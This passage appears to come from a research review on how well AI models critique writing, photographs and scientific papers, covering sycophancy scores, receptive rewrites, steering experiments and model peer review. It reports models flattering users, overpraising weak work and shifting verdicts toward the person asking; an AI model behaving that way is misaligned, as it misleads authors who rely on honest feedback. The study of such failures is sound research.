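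Even among replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, the more receptive ones tended to have higher sycophancy scores (correlation 0.64). To test whether the wording caused this, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply, mainly because the judge now counted almost every comment as validating or more positive. On these measures, feedback C would probably look more sycophantic than feedback B, although both make the same objection. Training a critic to lower such a score could therefore make the critic ruder without making it more honest.

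The receptiveness score is only a rough guide. A model rates ten features of a reply, such as hedging, acknowledgement and hostility, and a formula combines them using weights fitted to people's ratings of 2,860 texts. On texts held out from the fitting, the scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings. Hostility has by far the largest weight, about three times that of hedging, so a comment that calls the poster pathetic can score much higher just by dropping the insult.

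### How much readers value the friendlier version

Isley and colleagues then asked 200 people to compare original replies with receptive rewrites. Each participant read five posts, said whether they thought the poster was in the wrong, and saw the two replies side by side without labels. The original was a human comment in half of the 100 pairs and a model's reply in the other half. Both replies in every pair told the poster they were in the wrong, and the rewrites were almost the same length as the originals.

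Participants rated the quality of each reply from 1 to 7. They also said which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to, and which writer they would rather ask for advice, on scales from −2 (definitely the original) to 2 (definitely the rewrite). The table gives the increase in receptiveness in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the human comments vary.

| | Human comments | Model replies |
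|---|---|---|
| Increase in receptiveness | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| Increase in quality rating | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Poster more likely to listen | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Would rather ask for advice | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred the rewrites of human comments even more strongly, rating them 1.66 points higher than the originals, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the preference.

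Naveed and Fain left open whether people disliked their objective persona for its manner or for its disagreement. In this experiment, the verdict stayed the same and the ratings still moved by a point and a half, so manner can matter a great deal. But no participant saw a reply that cleared the poster, so the experiment can't show how many would have preferred one.

Rewriting increased the receptiveness of model replies nearly as much as that of human comments, but improved their quality less than a tenth as much. The original model replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the original human comments, and the preference for a rewrite was weaker when the original was more receptive. A developer whose critic is already polite may therefore gain little by making it warmer.

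The participants were also outsiders guessing how a poster would react. A café owner who receives C might listen more than one who receives B, but this experiment didn't measure whether anyone took advice.

### Judging first and rewording afterwards

To measure whether receptiveness changes the judgement, Isley and colleagues turn their comparison between the poster's account and the neutral one into a score. An AI judge decides which reply puts less blame on the poster. If π is the model, their deference score is

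Syc(π) = the average of R over all the posts

where R is 1 if the reply to the poster is more lenient, 0 if the reply to the neutral account is more lenient, and ½ if they assign the same blame. A score of 0.5 means that, on average, it makes no difference whether the poster is the one asking. Because ties count as half,

share of posts where the poster gets the softer reply − share where the poster gets the harsher one = 2 × Syc(π) − 1

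so a score of 0.56 means that the first share is 12 percentage points larger than the second.

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50 without special instructions. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The researchers then tried two ways of making Claude and Gemini, the two less receptive of the three frontier models, more receptive. In one, they described receptive language and asked the model to use it. In the other, they let the model answer normally, then showed it its draft and asked for a receptive version with the same verdict and reasons.

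| | No special instructions | Asked to be receptive | Draft, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

On a sample of 200 posts, simply asking for receptiveness moved both models towards the poster. Claude went from a 6-point tilt against the poster to a 12-point tilt in the poster's favour. The shift came despite instructions that said to use receptive language to show engagement, not to concede. Drafting first almost eliminated the shift, while still raising receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini.

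Ibrahim and colleagues also used a model to reword finished answers without changing the facts, but the models they trained on those answers became less accurate. This may be because the trained models saw only the warm versions, so they had to work out the answer to a new question and phrase it warmly at the same time. With the two-step method, a model reaches its judgement in a draft before it is asked to reword that draft warmly. Neither study compares the two methods directly, so this explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a critic should decide what is wrong with a draft before considering how to say it.

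### What a preserved verdict can leave out

A judge can check the verdict on a moral quarrel in one step. A critique of a draft may point out several faults, each with its own evidence and advice, and a rewrite can lose some of these without changing the verdict. Suppose a model drafts this reply to the café owner: "The figures don't show that the card worked. Sales rise every December, so compare with last December." A receptive rewrite might say: "I can see why the card looks like a success. I'm not sure the figures show that yet, and a fairer comparison could help." Both replies reject the claim, but the second leaves out the yearly rise in December sales and the advice to compare with last December.

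Isley and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep the original comment's reasons, but the 97.9% figure covers only the verdict, and their check counted a softer verdict as the same. The instructions for rewriting human comments also discouraged "because" and "therefore" in explanations, since explaining can sound unreceptive. This advice may suit a quarrel between friends, but an author often needs the explanation to see why something is a fault.

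The deference score has a similar gap. In a difficult case that the researchers print in full, a man called his friend's opinion stupid. The reply to his own account said plainly that he was in the wrong, but the reply to the neutral account said he had acted only "slightly wrongly" and supported much of his position. The AI judge recorded the same blame in both because both condemned the insult. Priority depends on this kind of difference, since an author needs to know whether a fault is serious or slight.

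The score compares a model only with itself, so a critic that sent feedback A to everyone would score a perfect 0.5, as would one that never noticed the season. The two-step method has the same limitation. Its instructions tell the model not to add facts that the draft lacks, so it can keep an objection that the model has already made but can't add one that the model missed.

A developer could adapt the method to feedback by having the model list the faults, evidence and advice in its draft, then checking that each item is still in the friendlier version. With the café note, a checker would look for the mention of last December as well as a negative verdict.

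### Praise and agreement inside the model

If praise and agreement came from one mechanism, making a model friendlier would necessarily make it agree more often. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this in several open models. At each layer, one of the successive steps in a model's processing, they found separate directions for praise, agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims, in much the same way that Fein and colleagues found one for hedging. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, at about 0.99, but nearly unrelated by layer 25, at about 0.07. The similarity between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

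To test whether the model uses these directions separately, the researchers added a multiple of one direction to the model's internal activity while it was answering, a technique called steering. The table shows, in percentage points, the average change in the behaviour they were trying to increase, followed by the largest average change in any other behaviour.

| Model | Steering towards false agreement | Steering towards praise |
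|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6, other 1.0 | 9.3, other 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4, other 1.5 | 3.9, other 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1, other 0.6 | 38.8, other 7.9 |

So these models can produce more praise with little change in agreement, or more agreement with little change in praise. This fits the two-step result, where replies became friendlier without becoming more deferential. It is also consistent with the warmth-training result, because steering changes one direction at a time, whereas fine-tuning on warm replies teaches a model everything those replies have in common, including praise and the validation of feelings.

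Most of the evidence comes from simple arithmetic and factual questions, and the researchers wrote the praise into the replies. They also had no realistic test of flattery, although steering the model's agreement did not change its praise in a harder test with longer conversations. The praise was about the user or the question, as in "You are fantastic". Praise for a piece of work is harder to separate from judgement. "Your evidence is strong" is both a compliment and a claim about the evidence, and saying it to the café owner would get the main point wrong.

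### Making feedback less positive

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared several ways of reducing sycophancy in two small open models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). One of their tests reused Sharma and colleagues' measure of how positive a model's feedback is. They tried two sets of instructions, one gentle and one firm. The gentle instructions were to avoid being overly agreeable and to point out problems gently. The firm ones were to put truthfulness above approval, say clearly when the user was wrong, and point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence.

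They also tried steering, and pruning the model by setting 1,000 of its billions of weights to zero. They had designed both methods to stop a model from giving up correct factual answers when a user disagreed. The table shows the average positivity of the feedback.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.4 | 42.2 |
| Gentle instructions | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Firm instructions | 34.9 | 21.4 |
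| Steering | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| Pruning | 49.9 | 47.9 |

Both sets of instructions made the feedback much less positive, but steering and pruning did not do so reliably. Pruning had worked well on factual questions, cutting the rate at which Llama gave way to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% on one set of tests. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces overly positive feedback. This broadly fits the separation between praise and agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, so a model that has learned not to give way on facts may still praise a poem too much.

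The test did not measure whether the less positive feedback was any better. A model could score lower on positivity by naming the worst fault in each text, or by finding fault with everything. There is some reason to worry, because the gentle instructions also lowered Llama's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 57.0% to 35.9%, and on general trivia from 62.4% to 37.2%. With the firm instructions, Llama's scores fell much less, but Qwen's knowledge score dropped from 67.9% to 52.4%. A developer who measured only positivity would have counted each of these changes as an improvement. These are small models, though, and a newer one might follow the same instructions without losing accuracy.

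A model that resists users can also be stubborn and reject correct suggestions. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions that contradicted their first answers, and made half of the suggestions correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. When the researchers added instructions against sycophancy, models tended to follow both the user and the trustworthy source less often.

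Being harder to persuade is a problem in a conversation about a draft, because the author often knows things that the critic doesn't. Suppose the café owner replies to C with several years of accounts showing that this café, unlike most, has never been busier in December than in other months. A good critic would withdraw the objection, but a model that had only become harder to persuade would repeat it.

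## How good model feedback on essays and creative work is

Each stage of training can push a model towards courteous criticism that misses the main fault, but only studies of finished feedback can show how often models write it. In these studies, model feedback is usually specific and often rated higher than human feedback, but it is less reliable at identifying the most important faults. Most of the studies can't distinguish faults the model missed from faults it detected but left out.

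### Short stories with planted faults

Researchers can be fairly sure that a story has a fault if they put it there. Rashkin and colleagues started with 326 stories of a few sentences each and made three damaged copies of each. They swapped two neighbouring sentences in one copy and deleted a sentence in another. For the third, they used a program to translate the story from English to German and back ten times. In a story about a family who ask a stranger to take their photograph, the repeated translation turned "They obliged" into "You hesitated".

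Eight models gave feedback on all 1,304 stories, in response to eight versions of the request. Three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback after writing their own comments on the story, which makes the ratings more trustworthy than most preference data. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-3.5 | Bloomz 176B |
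|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to this story | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Suggestions are correct | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Addresses the biggest problem | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Addresses the planted damage | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

GPT-4's suggestions were nearly always specific and usually correct, so its feedback had substance. All eight models scored lower for addressing the biggest problem than for being correct, so they often made a fair point about a less important problem.

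The scoring makes 0.76 hard to interpret. A rater who saw no big problem in a story gave even good feedback a zero on this question. But a single relevant suggestion anywhere in a long list earned full marks, and replies that only called the story perfect were not counted.

The planted damage was not always the worst fault either. Some stories still read quite well with a sentence deleted, and when a model called such a story perfect, raters agreed 42% of the time. A model that missed the deletion may therefore have overlooked only a minor flaw.

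The models' success also depended on the kind of damage. The eight models' average score for addressing the damage was 0.58 for translated stories, 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. Bad translation leaves strange words on the page, but a critic can detect a missing sentence only by following the events. The café note is more like the story with a missing sentence, because every sentence in it reads well and the fault is a comparison the owner didn't make.

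### Stories that models called perfect

Every request told the models to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if the story had no problems. Three quarters of the stories were damaged, so a model that gave this verdict at random would give it to an undamaged story 25% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with an average of 52% of its "perfect" verdicts going to undamaged stories. GPT-4 averaged 40%. It called a quarter of all the stories perfect, while Gemini called 7% perfect.

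On average, the eight models called 23% of the undamaged stories perfect, and 21% of the stories with a missing sentence. So an author told that a story was perfect would have learned almost nothing about whether it had a missing sentence. People also disagree about what counts as perfect, and raters accepted only 58% of the "perfect" verdicts on undamaged stories.

In most of these cases, the models failed to find a fault. The requests asked for any problems and did not mention an author's feelings, so little in them called for tact. A general habit of praise could still have led the models to leave out some objections, but the study had no condition that would show this.

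Models' suggestions scored lowest for correctness when the models were told to spot the one problem in a story. A request for one sentence about the most important problem produced equally short replies but scored 0.54 for addressing the biggest problem, compared with 0.44 for the request to spot the problem, so brevity doesn't fully explain the poor results. GPT-3.5 did especially badly when told to spot the problem without seeing any examples. It called 85% of the stories perfect, but only 26% of those were undamaged, which is almost exactly what chance would produce.

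Half of the requests included two sample stories, one with feedback that the third sentence was incoherent and should be removed, and the other with feedback that the text was perfect. With these samples, models called stories perfect 24% of the time instead of 12%, and their average score for addressing the biggest problem fell from 0.63 to 0.58. Rashkin and colleagues noticed that the models tended to repeat the sample feedback instead of responding to the new story. The models weren't being trained here, but they copied the wording of a critique without the reading that led to it, much as a model might in fine-tuning.

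The models also reported faults that weren't there. They sometimes criticised fables as unrealistic because the animals talked. They suggested changes of style or extra detail more often than the raters did, and less often wrote that nothing was wrong.

### Teachers and models on the same essays

A more recent comparison is much more favourable to the models. In *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 69 argumentative essays by American students in their last year of high school. Two of 14 writing instructors commented on each essay, as did GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B. The instructors and models all had to attach each comment to particular sentences, identify which part of the argument it concerned, and rank their three most urgent comments.

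Instructors and models distributed their comments similarly, with about 40% on the essay's claims and the fewest on rebuttals. But the models commented on more of the text. Claude's comments covered 82% of an average essay and GPT-5.2's covered 88%, compared with 43% for instructors.

Two comments on the same essay overlapped 17.0% of the time when they came from different instructors, and 18.0% of the time when one came from an instructor and the other from a model. So models and instructors commented on the same parts of an essay about as often as different instructors did, although the models' wider coverage made overlaps more likely.

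Instructors and models agreed little on urgency. When two comments overlapped and both had a rank from one to three, the ranks matched in 38.5% of cases, compared with about a third for random ranks. This figure includes pairs of instructors and pairs of models as well as mixed pairs, so it doesn't show that the models had poor priorities. It suggests that an ordinary student essay may not have a single worst fault that all experts would name. The café note is an easier case because one fault undermines its only claim.

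Two other college instructors then rated 105 of the comments, from five essays, without knowing who had written them. They gave 1,430 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages for comments on particular sentences. Liu and colleagues call the first two qualities specificity and actionability, but their definitions are looser than the ones used for story feedback. Specificity is how much detail a comment gave, and actionability is whether the student would know what to change.

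| | Instructors | Models | Difference | Difference adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 1.96 | 3.80 | +1.85 | +0.45 |
| Clear what to change | 2.21 | 3.61 | +1.40 | +0.42 |
| Accuracy of content | 3.71 | 4.35 | +0.65 | +0.24 |
| Clarity | 2.85 | 3.42 | +0.57 | +0.12 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.35 | +0.43 | +0.17 |
| Accuracy of location | 4.19 | 4.38 | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

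The models scored higher than the instructors on everything except tone, which measured how encouraging the comments were. In the general comments that summed up each essay, their tone score was 0.75 points lower than the instructors'. These ratings are nearly the opposite of what one would expect if the models had learned only to sound like good critics, in which case they should have done best on tone and worst on accuracy and detail.

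This conclusion rests on only five essays and two raters, and the raters agreed only moderately (0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The instructors were also commenting on strangers' essays for a study, and may have written less than they would for their own students.

### How much of the lead comes from length

The models' comments on sentences averaged 84 words, and the instructors' averaged 35. To estimate the effect of this difference, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to all 85 of these comments together:

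rating = β₀ + β₁ × number of words

For level of detail, β₁ was 0.033, so a comment 30 words longer scored about one point higher on average. The researchers then compared how far the models' and the instructors' comments lay above or below the regression line on average. By this measure, the models' lead in detail fell from 1.85 points to 0.45, which suggests that length could account for about three quarters of the original lead.

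This method probably overestimates the effect of length, and so underestimates the models' advantage at equal length. If the models' comments were one point better for reasons unrelated to length, and length had no effect, the line would still slope upwards because the better comments would also tend to be longer. The adjusted lead would then be less than one point.

Length is also hard to separate from content. Goldberg and colleagues found that padding alone raised experts' ratings of scientific reviews, so some of the advantage here may come from length alone. But explaining why a fault matters, or how to fix it, takes words too. The instructors' comments were easier to read, at about a 14-year-old's reading level compared with a university student's, and the instructors asked questions almost four times as often. A student might get more from a short question than from a long, thorough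 explanation.

The results do not show whether instructors or models missed faults or noticed them without mentioning them, because the raters judged only the comments that were made. Liu and colleagues had also told everyone which three parts of the argument to consider, choosing them from the parts that earlier markers had not rated as fully successful in that essay. This narrowed the search for faults.

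Students also did not revise their essays using the comments, and the better-rated comments might not have produced better essays if they had. In Naveed and Fain's email study, differences in feedback led to no clear difference in the final drafts.

### Why similar wording is a poor test of content

Another way to judge machine feedback is to measure how closely its text resembles feedback written by people. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if there are other words in between. If the sequence has k words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual score is

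2k / (m + n)

Suppose the human critique of the café note is feedback B: "December sales rise every year, so compare with last December." A model writes: "December sales never rise, so never compare with last December." Both texts have ten words, and eight of them match in order, so the score is 16/20, or 0.80, even though the model denies the fact and reverses the advice. Another model writes: "You are always busier at Christmas. Use the same month a year earlier." This makes the right objection, but its 13 words share only "year" with B, so it scores 2/23, or 0.09.

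Other measures use a language model to compare meanings instead of exact words. They would probably treat "Christmas" and "December" as related, but they can still give a high score to two texts that cover the same topic and reach different conclusions.

Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, tested four such measures on criticism of photographs. They took 1,227 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, each with three critiques by other users. Nine models critiqued the same photographs. The researchers compared each model critique with the three human ones and kept the highest score. To see how closely people's critiques resemble each other, they compared each human critique with the other two in the same way.

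| Measure | What it compares | Range for the nine models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Words in the same order | 0.128 to 0.147 | 0.147 |
| BERTScore | Meanings of individual words | 0.055 to 0.103 | 0.114 |
| SBERT | Overall topic | 0.594 to 0.649 | 0.514 |
| BLEURT | Learned estimate of equivalence | −0.932 to −0.601 | −1.077 |

On the last two measures, every model's critiques resembled the human ones more than the human ones resembled each other. On ROUGE-L, the best model matched the human score. A developer could support almost any claim about how humanlike the models' criticism was by choosing which measure in this table to report.

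Ghiasvand and colleagues then showed that the scores depend heavily on things other than the photograph. When they asked one model, Gemma-4-31B, for 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150, its BERTScore rose from 0.103 to 0.164, well above the human figure. They also had models write critiques from only the photograph's title and description. These critiques still scored between 0.541 and 0.608 on SBERT, higher than human critiques scored when compared with each other.

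Scores like these don't record whether a critique names a particular fault, so they can't show whether the critic missed the fault or noticed it and didn't mention it. A low score doesn't show that the critic failed either, since two good critics may choose different faults. Two people compared 150 pairs of critiques, each with one by a model and one by a human, and rated how far the two made the same points. The average rating was 2.59 out of 5, where 2 means mostly different. They did not rate pairs of human critiques, so it isn't clear whether two human critics would have agreed more often.

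### Critiques of the same photographs

The text of the critiques is more informative. In one post, a photographer shared a mostly blurred street scene taken at night and asked whether another part should have been in focus. A small model, InternVL3-8B, called the blur intentional and said it created depth. A much larger one, Kimi-K2.6, said the blur seemed accidental, pointed out that the neon sign should have been sharp, and suggested a camera setting that would fix it.

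Kimi pointed out the fault. InternVL3-8B described the blur but presented it as a strength. It may not have recognised the blur as a fault, or it may have recognised the fault and interpreted it kindly. To find out, one would have to show it the photograph without the photographer's message and ask for the worst technical problem. Ghiasvand and colleagues give four such posts as illustrations. The larger models answered the photographer's question in all four, but four chosen examples can't establish how often this happens.

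They also asked four language models to judge which of two critiques would be more useful to the photographer. The judges preferred GPT-5.5's critique to a forum user's in 85% to 99% of cases, or 75% to 93% with the shorter word limit. They disagreed about the smallest models. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's critique 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 only 9% of the time. No people took part, and language models may favour writing like their own, but the agreement about GPT-5.5 is hard to dismiss. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 are the newest critics in any of these studies, and later models may well do better.

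Even the strongest models were less selective than people. Human critics mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and mood in 11%, whereas GPT-5.5 mentioned composition in 99% and mood in 64%. The researchers counted keywords, which probably exaggerates the gap because people often describe composition without using the technical terms. Still, the gap fits the finding that GPT-5.2 commented on almost all of an essay. A critic that covers everything is more likely to mention the most serious fault, but the author then has to work out which remark describes it.

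### Praise that the work has not earned

A critique can name every fault and still praise the work too much. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) set out to measure excess praise directly. They argue that the right amount of praise depends on how good a contribution is and what is expected of the person who made it. For example, a child who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves the same one.

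They score the quality of the contribution, V, and the expected ability of the user, E, from 0 to 1. The amount of praise that the contribution warrants is

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that turns reward differences into probabilities. Warranted praise therefore rises as the user exceeds expectations, but never goes above α. If P is the amount of praise in the reply, the excess is P − W, or zero if the reply contains less praise than the contribution deserves. The researchers calculate this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and add the three together with different weights.

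Two of the researchers set the constants by judging 1,000 replies. Two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing about the method agreed only moderately with those judgements, so the exact rates depend on the researchers' standards. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable because the same standard applies to each condition.

The researchers gave the model the user's contribution, sometimes adding "What do you think?" The table shows how often the praise was excessive.

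| Model | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The contribution was the same each time, so the extra praise came from the request, not from better work or the model's inability to judge it. But the study did not record whether the model left out a criticism, so it shows excessive praise but neither of the two failures. An author who asks for feedback is in much the same position as a user who adds "What do you think?", and should probably discount the compliments.

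Excessive praise was rare on questions with right or wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of answers to chemistry questions but 41.9% of contributions to moral questions. GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of the moral contributions. In one case, Claude told a therapist who had given a shallow moral argument that most people would not naturally reach such an answer. It also praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of a sentence the researchers had chosen because it sounded profound but meant very little.

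None of the contributions were essays or stories, so this is indirect evidence about feedback on writing. But judging a story is more like answering a moral question than a chemistry question, because there is no answer key to check the compliment against.

Users could also learn little from the praise about how well they had done. GPT-5.4 praised weak contributions too much and the best ones too little. From the contributions that deserved the least praise to those that deserved the most, the warranted amount rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12, while the actual amount rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. Most of the excess was praise of the result, such as calling an argument nuanced. Such praise is also a claim about the work, so it can mislead the author.

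### Generic feedback in a classroom

Lo, Wong and colleagues, in *Stretching AI's reach*, studied feedback that students received during a university course in Hong Kong. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, commented on 37 drafts of a 1,500-word report on local history. The system gave it the assignment, a nine-item marking scheme, and instructions to illustrate both strengths and weaknesses with examples from the draft.

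Two of the researchers checked all 333 comments and found 86% accurate. But 59% gave no example, despite the instructions. An accurate comment could also be almost empty, such as one that recommended "a closer review for minor errors" without identifying any. Feedback A would probably count as accurate by this standard too, since other factors did affect the café's sales. Five of the six students interviewed said some of the feedback was too general to be useful.

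Nine in ten comments combined praise with criticism, which makes the feedback look balanced, but the examples favored strengths. Among the accurate comments that had examples, 69% illustrated only strengths and 22% only weaknesses. A student might learn exactly which source had worked well, but only be told that the analysis "lacks depth", with no example of where.

This pattern could mean that the model found faults but softened them into vague comments. Lo and colleagues suggest that it learned this from raters who rewarded supportive language, but they did not test this. The model had also been instructed to act as a professor who encourages students. A model that could recognise good passages but not locate weak ones would produce the same pattern, so the figures can't show which failure occurred.

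In the inaccurate comments, the model seems to have missed errors rather than softened its criticism of them. Nearly two thirds of these comments concerned references, and those typically said the citations were consistent when they weren't, often in wording borrowed from the marking scheme. A tactful critic who had noticed the errors could have said less about them.

A model can make mistakes in its feedback even when it has the right answers. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's feedback on a practice statistics exam in Munich. The model had the correct solution to every question, which is rarely possible with essays, but about 7% of its 2,389 comments still contained errors, ranging from small technical slips to misleading explanations.

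One of the Hong Kong drafts had a fault as serious as the one in the café note. The student was supposed to explain the historical significance of public transport, but wrote at length about the Peak Tram's capacity and building materials, and evaluated the wrong museum. The teacher pointed out both problems, while the model praised the "detailed account" and the museum evaluation.

The system had given the model the assignment, so the model had at least some of the information it needed to object. But Lo and colleagues did not ask the model to assess the draft again in any other way, and it isn't clear whether it could have found the faults.

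## How good model reviews of scientific papers are

Before publishing a scientific paper, a journal or conference usually asks several researchers to review it. Their reviews list strengths and weaknesses, and many conferences also ask for a score. Authors and editors expect reviews to find fault, so a model that imitates them learns a thorough and critical form, unlike the gentle comments that teachers write on essays. The model can still learn this form better than the content. It would then probably produce a long list of plausible objections instead of feedback A, and the author would have to work out which ones matter.

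Even so, scientific reviewing has produced some of the strongest results in favour of model critics.

### Why matching scores is a weak test

Researchers have often judged model reviewers by whether their scores or recommendations match people's. One reason to doubt this test, given by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, is that human verdicts depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model can therefore agree with people as much as they agree with each other and still often disagree with them. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, found this for GPT-5 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,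 agreement was 0.36 between GPT-5's ratings and the human reviewers' ratings, and 0.34 among the human reviewers.

A score also doesn't record what the reviewer found. Two reviewers who rejected the café note would agree perfectly on the verdict, even if one rejected it for lacking a photograph of the loyalty card and the other because of the season. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) similarly argues that measures of fluency, general helpfulness and overlap with human reviews don't establish whether a reviewer identified the important problems and put them first.

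### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim and colleagues split reviews into single criticisms, each about one aspect of a paper. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 of these criticisms, on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted their original manuscripts, so the models could read the same version as the human reviewers. The models could also open supplementary files and computer code, run commands, and search the web except for the publishers' sites.

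The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. If they found it at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

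| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by almost 12 percentage points. This is a demanding comparison, because each paper had about three human reviewers and the scientists chose the best one after reading all their reviews. Claude and Gemini were statistically tied with the best human reviewer, and all three models clearly beat the worst.

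The models' advantage came mainly from the significance of their criticisms. They were correct less often than the best human, with about 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms judged incorrect compared with 8% of the human's. The models may have scored high on evidence partly because they were told to support every criticism with quotations.

The ratings of significance are the least certain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

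### The limit of five criticisms

Kim and colleagues allowed each model at most five criticisms per paper. The models made 4.2 on average, while people, who had no limit, made 8.8. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter standard for the models, but it can also raise their pass rates. If a human reviewer makes four excellent criticisms and points out five typing errors, the pass rate is 44%. A model that makes three excellent criticisms and one mistake has a pass rate of 75%, even though it gives the author fewer good criticisms. In total, the best human reviewers earned 544 passes and GPT-5.2 earned 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's 48.6% of the time.

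A later test suggests that the newer GPT-5.4 can make more than five criticisms without their quality falling. When the limit was raised to 15, it made about twice as many, and its pass rate stayed above 93%. It also made 42% of the human reviewers' best criticisms, up from 27%. However, a language model rated the criticisms in this test, and it seems to have been lenient. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had passed about 60%.

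### Misjudging what matters in a field

The scientists also wrote comments on the reviews, including 132 that praised something specific about a model and 260 that complained. They most often praised models for checking statistics and methods, and next most often for reading the authors' code. In a physics paper, GPT-5.2 noticed that a central equation did not clearly match the algorithm, which no other reviewer had checked. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long.

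The most frequent complaints were that models didn't know what was normal in a field (54 comments) and that they made excessive demands (46). For example, GPT-5.2 treated it as a serious gap that a particle physics paper didn't publish everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The observation was accurate, but CERN keeps that material internally and physicists don't expect a paper to include it.

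Another 37 comments were about a model saying something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, but the authors had explained their correction and given the equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the length of the material. A model that runs out of room while reading many files has to summarise what it has read, and the summary can omit the relevant passage.

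None of these errors come from tact. The scientists commented on what annoyed or impressed them, so their comments don't show how often each error occurred and don't contradict the models' high average for significance. A model can choose important topics most of the time and still badly misjudge what a particular field requires.

### Several models, similar objections

Kim and colleagues also paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two models and 3% of pairs from two humans. A journal that replaced three human reviewers with three models would therefore get a narrower range of objections, and agreement between the models wouldn't be independent confirmation of an objection.

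A single model added to a human panel is much less repetitive. It raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 26% that a second human raised. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of these were correct. The models resembled people more in what they commented on than in what they said about it. Three models together commented on 83% of the things that human reviewers criticised, but made the same criticism of only 46%.

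Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found similar repetition with another method. They converted reviews of 60 ICLR papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and wording. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 out of a maximum of 1, while reviews by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.882. The gap widened when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain it.

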